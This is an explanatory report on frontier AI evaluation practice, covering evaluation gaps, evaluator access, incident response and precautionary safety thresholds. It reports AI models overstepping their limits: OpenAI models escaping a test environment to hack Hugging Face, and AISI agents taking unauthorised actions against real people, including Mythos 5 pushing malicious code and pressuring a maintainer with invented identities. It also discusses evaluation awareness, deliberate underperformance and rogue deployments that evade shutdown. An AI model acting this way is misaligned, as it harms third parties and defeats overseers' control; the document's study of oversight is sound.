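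Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" differently from Apollo, to mean that a model's results in tests before release don't reliably predict how useful or dangerous it will be in the world. More tests would help with Apollo's gap, but not necessarily with this one. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research made a similar point in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), saying it was very difficult to learn much from results beyond the specific settings in which a model was tested.

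A longer testing window helps less if the model changes afterwards. AISI tested Mythos Preview and later received a newer checkpoint, which became the first model to complete "Cooling Tower", the second of AISI's simulated networks. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI concluded that later versions of a model can change its estimate of what the best models can do, even without a new release. A company that gives evaluators an early version so that they have more time may therefore release a more capable version than the one they tested.

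Governments can also make evaluators wait. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, citing Politico, reports that the White House asked both companies in September 2026 not to share new models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. By October, the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

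Some evaluations start only after release. METR lists its assessments of the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as having no company involvement. It published the R1 assessment in March 2025, about six weeks after DeepSeek had made the model available for anyone to download, so nobody could have withdrawn it whatever METR found.

### Danger before release

In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued that testing a powerful AI model just before release is too late, because a company can put the public at risk just by having the model or using it internally. For most products, testing before sale is early enough. A car can't injure a customer before it is sold, so crash tests can wait until the design is nearly finished.

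Someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can run it without the developer's safeguards. METR points out that this risk is unusually hard to undo. A company can end the risks from other uses by taking the model off the market or stopping its staff from using it, but someone might still steal the weights for as long as the company keeps them, even if it never trains the model further.

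Employees might also misuse a model that the public has never seen, for ideological or practical reasons. METR adds that society probably does not want a few people to decide in secret how to use very powerful systems. Finally, the model itself might pursue goals nobody intended. An AI agent working inside the company could sabotage research or copy its own weights to outside computers, and it might do so during training. A test that the company runs just before release comes too late for any of these.

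METR still considers testing before release necessary, but it wanted companies to test earlier, at the latest before staff use a model widely. It wanted them to forecast a model's capabilities before training it, and not to train one that their safeguards could not handle. It also recommended that companies improve internal security and monitoring, publish how they make these decisions, and protect employees who report violations.

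Company policies only partly meet this objection. OpenAI's framework, for example, requires safeguards during development only at the Critical level. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns*, OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that Astra might have reached that level for hacking, and then paused those internal activities involving the model that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements. The finding came nearly four weeks before Astra's release, which is early by the standard of a framework built around release. But OpenAI's staff were already working with the model under controls that the company now considered too weak.

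### Harm done during the tests

In July 2026, a cyber evaluation itself caused harm. GPT-5.6 Sol and another OpenAI model, then unreleased, exploited a previously unknown software flaw to break out of OpenAI's isolated test environment, and went on to hack Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR had released its evaluation of Sol only weeks before the attack, but that evaluation concerned automated AI research, so it gave no assurance about hacking. In August, METR published a short independent investigation of the incident.

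Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had reached the internet and other organisations' systems during security evaluations. CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* reports that the company blamed a setup error in an outside evaluator's test environment.

AISI found an incident of its own at about the same time. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs, across seven models, that AISI carried out to compare two simulated networks. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet that targeted real people and organisations. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure a person who had to approve it. That person refused. AISI has found no real-world harm from these actions, but it admits that in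 several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in a single run. Agents exceeded their task in 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%) and in 1 of the 35 with Sol (3%). Those percentages aren't good estimates of how often the models would do this elsewhere. The runs were not independent, because one agent had left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. AISI had also set up some runs wrongly, which led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. The setup errors can't be the whole explanation, because agents also exceeded their task in some runs with the right instructions. AISI is not certain when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world.

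AISI had given these agents internet access on purpose, so that they could download tools as a real attacker would. They did not break out of anything, unlike OpenAI's models at Hugging Face. The companies' filters against hacking were off, and until then AISI had not told the agents to stay away from real people, because it was not clear that models with safety training needed telling. AISI had itself measured the rapid growth in hacking ability, but it concedes that it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced".

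The tests were also slow to reveal what was happening. The actions began on 25 July, but the institute's security team did not notice unusual data leaving its systems until the morning of 28 July. AISI stopped the runs within an hour of that alert, but its monitoring had not been designed to watch an evaluation in progress.

### Safer tests and the time they take

All three organisations then paused some of their work. AISI suspended its riskiest cyber evaluations until it had tightened its controls on internet access, set up real-time monitoring of each run, and reviewed how it designs tests. On 1 October, about two months after the incident, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most evaluation activity. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, it grows by about 40% in two.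 AISI did test Astra before its release, so the pause did not stop all of its work on new models.

Anthropic suspended outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models for several weeks. It has since added an automatic monitor that checks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. According to CNA, the monitor blocks these actions before they happen, ends the task and alerts a person.

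OpenAI's changes extended further into training. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of spotting a concern. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are meant to pause the activity. That would be much faster than the three days AISI needed, though a fast agent could do a lot in an hour. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used by the work it covers. In August, a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting for secure environments, although OpenAI was moving its safety work first.

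These precautions can make the results less informative. AISI turned off filters and allowed internet access because an attacker might have a model without filters and would certainly have internet access. If evaluators restrict the network too tightly for an agent to fetch the tools it needs, it may fail a task that it could help a real attacker complete. AISI hopes to avoid this by controlling access in detail instead of removing it, but someone must still foresee what the agent might do with each permitted connection.

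US agencies have adopted a similar approach. On 16 October 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during AI training and evaluation. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that developers should expect agents to frequently find and exploit mistakes in their set-up. Developers should also assess the risks before starting a training run or an evaluation, and begin only when their leadership is satisfied with the result.

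Some evaluators want outsiders to begin testing during training. Hobbhahn wrote on X that public release was no longer the important barrier, since a capable model with the wrong goals would already cause harm during training or internal tests. NPR reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have said they are expanding their work with outside evaluators. Placing some of these evaluators inside the companies could let testing begin earlier, but the model would still be changing, so they would have to repeat the tests as training continued.

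Forecasting could give a company more warning than any test, since the company can do it before the model exists. But forecasts rely on trends like AISI's. Someone who used the eight-month doubling time in November 2025 would have expected the length of cyber task that models could complete to grow about 1.7 times in six months. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, it would have grown about 2.4 times, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded that trend too.

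Testing earlier also means choosing precautions before anyone has measured what the model can do. A developer can assume that the model is more capable than its predecessors and contain it accordingly, but this makes tests slower and perhaps less realistic. Chan, who had left METR by then, told Axios that earlier testing, tighter isolation and monitoring would all help. He did not think they solved the underlying problem, that people would be trying to build a secure container for something much smarter than they are.

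## Evaluators who depend on the developer for access

An outside evaluator can start testing early only if the developer allows it. The developer also chooses which version of the model to hand over, which employees may answer questions, and often what the evaluator may publish. METR, Apollo Research and similar organisations admit this dependence. In 2026 some companies gave them far more access than before, but still controlled much of what reached the public.

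### What each kind of access lets an evaluator conclude

A developer can grant one kind of access without the others. AISI, for example, has often tested models it had no permission to fine-tune.

| Access | What an evaluator can learn | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | What the released product does for an ordinary user | Whether a failure came from inability, a refusal or a filter |
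| Helpful-only version | What the model does when it rarely refuses | Whether it underperformed for some other reason |
| Raw reasoning | Whether the model's written reasoning mentions cheating or being tested | Whether the text leaves anything out |
| Permission to train the model further | Whether examples of a task bring out a hidden ability | What better software or a larger budget would add |
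| Checkpoints from training | When an ability or habit appeared | What later training will change |
| Internal documents and incident records | What happened in real use, and whether the company's public account matches | Anything the company did not record or share |

In 2024, most outside evaluators were limited to black-box testing, in which they could study only a model's inputs and outputs. Apollo Research's *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) introduced a paper of the same name, which Stephen Casper led and Apollo staff helped write. Apollo wanted evaluators to look inside a model as well, to see why it behaved as it did. The paper also argued for access to code, training data and the results of a company's own tests.

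Evaluation awareness has since strengthened the case for deeper access, and Apollo Research (2026) argued in May that evaluators must therefore examine a model's internal workings. More black-box tests would not solve the problem, because a model that adjusts its behaviour for one test can do so for the next. Access to checkpoints is also valuable. In Apollo's study with OpenAI, researchers saw o3's awareness of testing grow during training, which they could not have seen from the released model alone.

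Evaluators can use incident records to study what models did outside a test. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that the investigators took no payment and that OpenAI could redact non-public information. They covered events from 26 June to 13 July, but not earlier episodes during training or OpenAI's own investigation and repairs. They could therefore describe the attack in detail, but not establish whether OpenAI had missed earlier warnings or fixed the causes.

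Internal documents can also contradict what a company tells the public. METR read the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026, along with other unpublished data. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" in Anthropic's AI development, which no test of a released model would have shown.

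### Why the developer decides

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar* (2024) found that evaluations took place at the companies' discretion, and that evaluators without an existing relationship with a company had limited access. METR's list suggests how much such relationships matter. Of the 15 evaluations METR lists between March 2023 and September 2026, it did 12 in partnership with the developer. The other three were of Chinese models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families, which METR could download without permission.

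METR takes no payment for its evaluations and is funded by donations. But it accepts model access and tokens from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and uses them for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Donors could pay for the tokens, but they can't buy access to an unreleased model or its raw reasoning if the developer refuses to share them.

Access usually comes with a contract, and some of METR's earlier agreements required it to submit evaluation reports to the company for review and approval. The campaign group Torchbearer Community objects that evaluators depend on the companies for access, timing and confidentiality terms, and that staff at both belong to the same circles. METR concedes much of this but concludes that evaluators need better terms.

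Developers have security reasons to control access, since every extra person who can reach a model's weights or training methods is someone through whom a competitor or a hostile government might get them. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that evaluators also have secrets to protect. A developer that sees the questions in a private test could train on them, and later scores would mean little. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) describe technical safeguards that could let outsiders examine a model remotely while protecting both sides. These safeguards would weaken the security objection to deeper access, but developers could still refuse it.

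Apollo Research proposes that a trusted outsider read sensitive training records and publish only the conclusion. A company could then support a claim about its training without revealing how it trains. One evaluator could also build expertise across several developers, although Apollo says this works only if such reviews become normal practice. The company would still know its own systems better than any outsider, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that outside assessments can complement internal ones but not replace them.

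Evaluators who depend on a developer for access can still criticize it publicly. METR (2026) criticized Anthropic's report on automated research after receiving unpublished material from the company. METR tried to mark each place where its view relied on evidence that readers could not see, but it did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

### Two evaluations of OpenAI models

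METR evaluated both GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol before release, in partnership with OpenAI, but it depended more on the company for GPT-5.6 Sol. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR trusted OpenAI's assurances about elicitation and training, but it also had usable measurements from its own tasks. Those measurements would still have provided a lower bound if the assurances had been wrong.

METR's own tests had weakened, and it did not trust the estimates they gave for Sol, so it relied more on the benchmark scores shared by OpenAI, the company it was evaluating. If those scores had been misleading, METR would have had little to rely on except the long-term trend.

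### What METR conceded about its Frontier Risk Report

From 16 February to 16 March 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR wanted to find out whether the AI agents these companies used internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company let METR test its most capable internal model and read the model's raw reasoning. Each also shared unpublished information about how its staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies decided which of their secrets it could disclose, and METR then wrote a public report on the industry.

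METR concluded that the agents plausibly could have started a small rogue deployment, but not made it highly robust against efforts to find it and shut it down. METR says the access allowed it to state this limit "without the caveats needed by previous projects". The pilot also covered the companies' unreleased models, which evaluations tied to a release would have missed. But METR warned that agents would probably become much more able to sustain a rogue deployment within months.

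The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR considered a real improvement on earlier agreements. It sent them a draft a week before publication and made only minor edits in response. But in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the authors admit that "this pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability", and give four reasons:

- Any company could have left without public notice until it approved the use of its unpublished information.
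- Companies could redact or anonymise anything unpublished about themselves. METR told readers only when it judged a redaction highly relevant to its conclusions, and some interesting supporting details disappeared without a note.
- METR needed good relations with the companies. This influenced the design of the pilot, including the right to leave quietly, and led METR to challenge relatively few redactions.
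- METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies.

METR stands by its conclusions, and these admissions don't show that any of them is wrong. Companies' right to withdraw quietly is probably the most serious problem for a report on a whole industry. Readers know that four companies took part, but they can't tell whether a fifth joined and then withdrew. If a company is more likely to withdraw when the findings look bad, the companies that remain will look safer than the industry as a whole.

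When METR gives no warning about redactions, readers know only that METR did not think the redacted material changed its conclusions. METR may well be right, but readers can't check without seeing the material.

### A report that readers cannot fully check

METR's next assessment was more in-depth and covered only Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up its research. This bears on some of the most serious capability thresholds, which concern AI that automates AI research.

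METR received benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on computing and on improvements in training methods, and internal staff surveys. It also interviewed about 15 employees on an agreed range of subjects, which was wide but excluded the most sensitive ones. In a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information as too sensitive. In an account of the terms quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR says that it submitted a report of about 100 pages and that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative".

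METR published its main finding, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Readers can partly check this against Anthropic's published version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which its models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). They have far less evidence for judging METR's finding that nothing seemed likely to stop progress over the next 12 months, because Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. METR was not confident in that finding, and said its understanding had changed several times as it received more detailed information.

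METR acknowledged that the public had to trust its judgement more than was ideal. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would have shown other companies how to go faster. That is a reasonable concern for both safety and business reasons. But Anthropic benefits in both cases, and outsiders can't tell which concern explains a particular redaction.

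### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, during that assessment, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside it with access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. In principle, such evaluators could watch a model during training, speak to the people building it, and investigate problems that no prepared test would have revealed.

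Anthropic's early choice of evaluator showed how hard it is to arrange independent evaluation. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture first and will pay it directly. The two companies already run a joint business group. An earlier open letter from a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic admits that there are no settled standards for funding, access or reporting, and has been discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

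In October Anthropic also gave six METR researchers employee-level access. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs welcomed this in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, but said that six people could not audit a leading AI company. He pointed out that the team has as many documents to go through as an employee does, and also has to design its own tests. If the team reports nothing about some part of the company, that may only mean nobody had time to look there.

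OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms, from which the table below draws.

| Organisation | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with access only to approved staff |
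| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, and no publication of results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

These agreements give outsiders rights they rarely had before. METR will be able to sample checkpoints and training records and choose its own priorities within the run. OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for technical reasons, for security or to protect intellectual property, but according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, it has agreed not to hide data merely because they are unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how redactions affect its conclusions, which readers of METR's pilot could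 not always expect.

Employees' statements are harder to use. Apollo can publish information from a conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that colleagues often ignore a certain alert, and no record shows this. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and its effect on the conclusions, but not what the engineer said.

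The terms fall short of what Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained that none of the evaluators could read employees' Slack messages and that only two seemed free to speak to employees at all. If someone who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

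Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher, recalled that outside auditors were still negotiating for small improvements in access during his last week there, although Altman had already publicly promised employee-like access.

OpenAI says these first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards. They may reveal that a model hides its intentions, but they were not designed to measure how much it could help someone attack a power grid or make a virus. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities could use the same kinds of access to check whether a model was trained on their questions, or whether a surprisingly low score first appeared at a particular checkpoint.

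### What happens to the findings

Giving evaluators access to evidence doesn't ensure that the public sees it or that the company acts on it. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how anyone can make sure the results are useful now that companies have promised evaluators access. Aswad's *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (2026) asks whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. METR's experience at Anthropic gives both questions some force, since METR had unprecedented access but could not publish most of its best evidence.

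For *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center, including Casper, looked at what companies did with findings that outsiders had managed to publish. They collected 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about leading models. The researchers classed 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard by the companies' own published standards.

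For 154 (86%) of the 179 findings that met the criteria for significant risk, the company had not publicly documented a specific and proportionate response. A response counted only if the company described a particular step, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and explicitly credited the finding. Policymakers had documented some use of 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

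The 25 serious findings with a documented response are a lower bound on how often companies acted, because the 86% counted as having no response may include problems that a company fixed quietly, or fixed publicly without mentioning who found them. But outsiders usually cannot find out whether a company fixed a dangerous flaw. The researchers compared AI with food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that formal requirements to respond, fix the problem and let someone verify the fix could make companies act more consistently.

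### What companies now have to allow

In the *White House Accord on Super Intelligence* of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI made a voluntary pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". NPR reported that, without uniform rules, evaluators still face a "lopsided power dynamic" and possible conflicts of interest. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI says its embedded evaluators help it meet the accord's commitments.

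A reader commenting on METR's summary of its pilot said the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. The accord changes that balance slightly, because each signatory now needs an outside evaluator to meet its commitment. But each signatory can still choose its evaluator, and an evaluator known for contesting redactions may lose the work to a more accommodating rival.

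The European Union can compel access, so an expert working for the European Commission would not need the developer's goodwill. Since August 2026, the Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and, if these are not enough to judge whether a company is complying, evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access to the model, including its source code, and fine a company that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

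This removes the dependence for the regulator but not for METR or Apollo, which have no right to demand anything themselves. The Act is also aimed mainly at models that companies place on the European market, so it gives the regulator less leverage over models that companies use only internally. Illinois will not require audits until 2028.

Elsewhere, even a government institute such as AISI relies on companies to grant access voluntarily, and in September the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to delay AISI's access to new models. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* urges policymakers to standardise access for outside evaluators. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress could subpoena the unredacted version of METR's report on Anthropic. That would let legislators see the evidence behind one assessment but would not give evaluators a right to carry out future ones.

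## Treating "cannot rule it out" as a reason to act

Even with full access to a model, an evaluator may finish without knowing whether it is dangerous. A developer that waited for proof before adding safeguards would release some dangerous models without them. Anthropic and OpenAI have instead followed a precautionary rule of adding stronger safeguards when they can no longer rule out the danger, even if no test has shown that it exists.

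### The rule and the safety buffer

In 2025, Anthropic's policy combined this rule with a safety buffer, a margin that triggers action before a model reaches the dangerous level. *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the policy required stronger safeguards if a model had reached a capability threshold, or if staff had not yet determined that it was "sufficiently far below" one. The buffer is the distance below the threshold, and the rule is that staff must add the safeguards unless they establish that distance.

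Suppose a company thinks a model that scores 80 on some test would be dangerous. With a buffer of 20 points, it adds safeguards at 60. That is enough if attackers get up to 20 points more out of the model than the testers did, or if the model improves by up to 20 points before the next test, but not if attackers get 15 points more and the model also improves by 15. Treating "cannot rule it out" as a reason to act matters when the company has no usable score, perhaps because its quick tests are saturated or a laboratory trial is still running. The company then adds safeguards before it knows whether the model is dangerous.

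The buffer compensates for weak elicitation and for the time between tests, while the rule covers saturated tests, inconclusive negative results and slow trials. Neither helps with a model that deliberately scores 30, because that score is far below the trigger and raises no doubt.

Developers also have to decide how large the buffer should be. Under its 2024 safety framework, Google DeepMind aimed to test models each time their effective computing power (which also counts better algorithms) grew sixfold, and after every three months of fine-tuning. It planned to set its early-warning tests low enough that a model would trip one before it could reach a dangerous level between rounds of testing. That requires a good estimate of how much capability testers miss. In AISI's cyber tests, a larger token budget alone lengthened the best models' time horizon about sevenfold, so a buffer that allowed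 only for a doubling would have been far too small.

### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Anthropic first used its stronger AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4. They were meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says that the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had been far enough below the threshold not to need them but was improving on the relevant tests. Anthropic therefore decided to apply the safeguards to its next most advanced model whether or not that model had been shown to need them. It wanted the safeguards ready before they became compulsory, and it expected to need practice running them.

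Anthropic's system card for Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 distinguishes rule-out tests, which are meant to show that a model is below a threshold, from rule-in tests, which are meant to show that it has crossed one. Most of Anthropic's tests were rule-out tests. Rule-in tests set a higher bar and cost more, because they usually involve an uplift trial. The main biology results were mixed.

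| Test | Anthropic's line | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon | Up to 2.8 times the control group's score is acceptable; 5 times is a significant added risk | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |
| Two long virology tasks, best results over five attempts | Below 50% rules the danger out; above 80% rules it in | 83% and 72% | 55% and 64% |
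| Weapons knowledge questions | Beats experts on at least 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| Four sets of laboratory questions | Matches people on all four | Matches them on three | Close on three |

Opus 4 crossed the rule-in line on one virology task and was well below it on the knowledge questions, although Anthropic thought human grading made those scores unreliable. In the planning trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan, which biosecurity specialists from Deloitte graded. People with internet access alone averaged 25%, and those who also had Opus 4 without its safeguards averaged 63%. This uplift was within the range Anthropic had called acceptable, but Anthropic still concluded that the result was too close to rule out the need for ASL-3.

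This was sensible for such a small trial. Anthropic gives a margin of 13 points on both averages. If that describes the spread among individuals, the uncertainty in each average is about a third as large, or a little over 4 points. Moving both averages by that much in the direction that increases uplift gives an uplift of about 3.3, above the acceptable limit. The same adjustment for Sonnet 4 gives about 2.2, still below it.

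The trial was also much better suited to ruling danger out than to showing that it existed. The control group scored 25%, so even a perfect plan would have scored only four times as much, and no model could have reached the fivefold threshold. Anthropic's alternative threshold was a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means the gain in score, it was also unreachable, because the largest possible gain was 0.75. Every participant also made errors that would have been critical failures in a real attempt.

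Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, quoted in Xataka On's *Claude 4 Envisions a Future Where AI Models Could Blackmail*, said the company was not claiming to know that Opus 4 was risky, but "it's close enough that we can't rule it out". Acting on that doubt was practical because the new safeguards were fairly narrow. Separate AI models read requests and answers and blocked a small class of weapons-related material, at first only on biology. Anthropic expected this to need only moderately more computing. It also introduced more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights, including limits on how quickly data could leave its systems. It kept the option of removing the protections if further study showed that Opus 4 didn't need them.

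Anthropic also had to show that Opus 4 did not need the next level, ASL-4. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that in 2023 the company had promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, and had not publicly done so. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic could still test for ASL-4 abilities, which its system card describes as the ability to substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme, though the card calls the work on that definition preliminary. But the company had not spelled out how it would protect a model with those abilities.

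### OpenAI's High ratings

OpenAI made a similar decision two months later about ChatGPT agent, a product that can browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* reported that this was the first launch OpenAI treated as High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

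The model did not pass every test. On questions about correcting faulty laboratory instructions, it scored below the median expert's 42%. On questions about practical know-how that scientists rarely write down, it beat the 80th-percentile PhD expert but not the experts' consensus answers. The testing company SecureBio found it about as good as OpenAI's earlier model o3, except on tasks that required finding and combining many sources. It correctly answered four of ten very hard questions of that kind, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3.

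Some of SecureBio's scores were probably too low. Partway through its tests, the model began answering after one short step of reasoning instead of searching at length, and it scored below o3 on the affected questions. Seven experts each spent three to five hours with a version that rarely refused. They thought it could greatly speed up the work of people who already had laboratory experience, but that its mistakes could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

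OpenAI based its decision on cumulative gains. Its earlier models were already on the cusp of the High level, and it argued that a series of small improvements could push a model over the threshold even if each one looked minor. Comparing a model with its predecessor can miss this. If every new model is 10% better than the last, and a company clears each one because it is only slightly better, the seventh will be nearly twice as capable as the model the company originally judged safe (1.1⁷ ≈ 1.95). Anthropic warned of the same "frog-boiling effect" in its test of creative biology, and declined to treat the similar scores of successive models as strong evidence of safety.

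In the same system card, OpenAI left the model's cyber rating below High. The model did about as well as o3 on hacking challenges, and no model could complete a simulated attack on an online shop without being given part of the solution. OpenAI did not apply the precautionary rule because it still had a test that its models clearly failed.

In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for choosing the High rating without definitive evidence. OpenAI gave the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same rating in August 2025 and explained the decision in almost the same words. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, again as a precaution.

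### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical level

OpenAI went from its first High rating in cybersecurity to its first Critical one in less than seven months. On 7 August 2026, it paused some internal work on Astra because it could not rule out the Critical level, and it designated the model Critical on 1 September. If it had waited for the designation, Astra would have stayed under the weaker controls for another 25 days.

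OpenAI could prepare the safeguards for ChatGPT agent while it finished testing, because a High rating requires them only before release. The doubt about Astra arose after staff had begun using the model. A larger buffer might have triggered the stricter controls before Astra became so capable.

### What the rule cannot do

Under the rule, a developer acts on an unclear result, but it still needs a test that shows the result is unclear. Anthropic treated Opus 4 as a borderline case but ruled out the danger for Sonnet 4 and released it under its ordinary protections. Yet Sonnet 4's scores on both virology tasks fell between the rule-out and rule-in thresholds, where Anthropic's own scheme called for more evaluation. Anthropic relied on the wider evidence, including the planning trial and the Deloitte experts, who found Sonnet 4 similar to the previous model. It conceded that the trial had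 used an earlier, probably less capable version of Sonnet 4. Anthropic may well have been right, but a developer that underestimated a model on such evidence would see no reason to apply the rule.

A developer can never use a saturated test to rule out a dangerous capability. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* finds that most publicly described multiple-choice tests of biological risk have saturated quickly. If a developer has only such tests, every new model will trigger the safeguards. That is tolerable if the safeguards impose little burden, in which case they become standard for the company's best models.

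Whether a small chance of danger justifies a safeguard depends heavily on the safeguard's cost. Let *p* be the chance that a model is dangerous, *L* the loss the safeguard would prevent if it is, and *S* the safeguard's cost. The safeguard is worthwhile if *p* × *L* is greater than *S*, or equivalently if *p* is greater than *S*/*L*. Suppose *L* is $10 billion. A filter that costs $50 million is worthwhile if the chance of danger is above 0.5%, so the company can justify it with little evidence that the model is dangerous. A pause in development that costs $4 billion is worthwhile only if the chance is above 40%.

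The case for a pause is weaker still if competitors carry on and their models would cause three-quarters of the same harm anyway. *L* then falls to $2.5 billion, and the pause would not be worth its cost even if the model were certainly dangerous. These figures are invented, and a critic could object that a company's lost revenue should not count as much as harm to the public. But they illustrate why a developer might add filters on suspicion alone and still refuse to stop work.

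Anthropic faced this problem at its higher safety levels. Its policy implied protecting models from the most capable state attackers. Anthropic cites a RAND report that calls such security "currently not possible" and says it would probably require help from national security agencies. Because its test results were uncertain, Anthropic had a weak case for that help, and American policy had meanwhile shifted towards competitiveness and growth. The company could have made compliance easy by defining the higher levels loosely, but said this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

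### Anthropic's new policy

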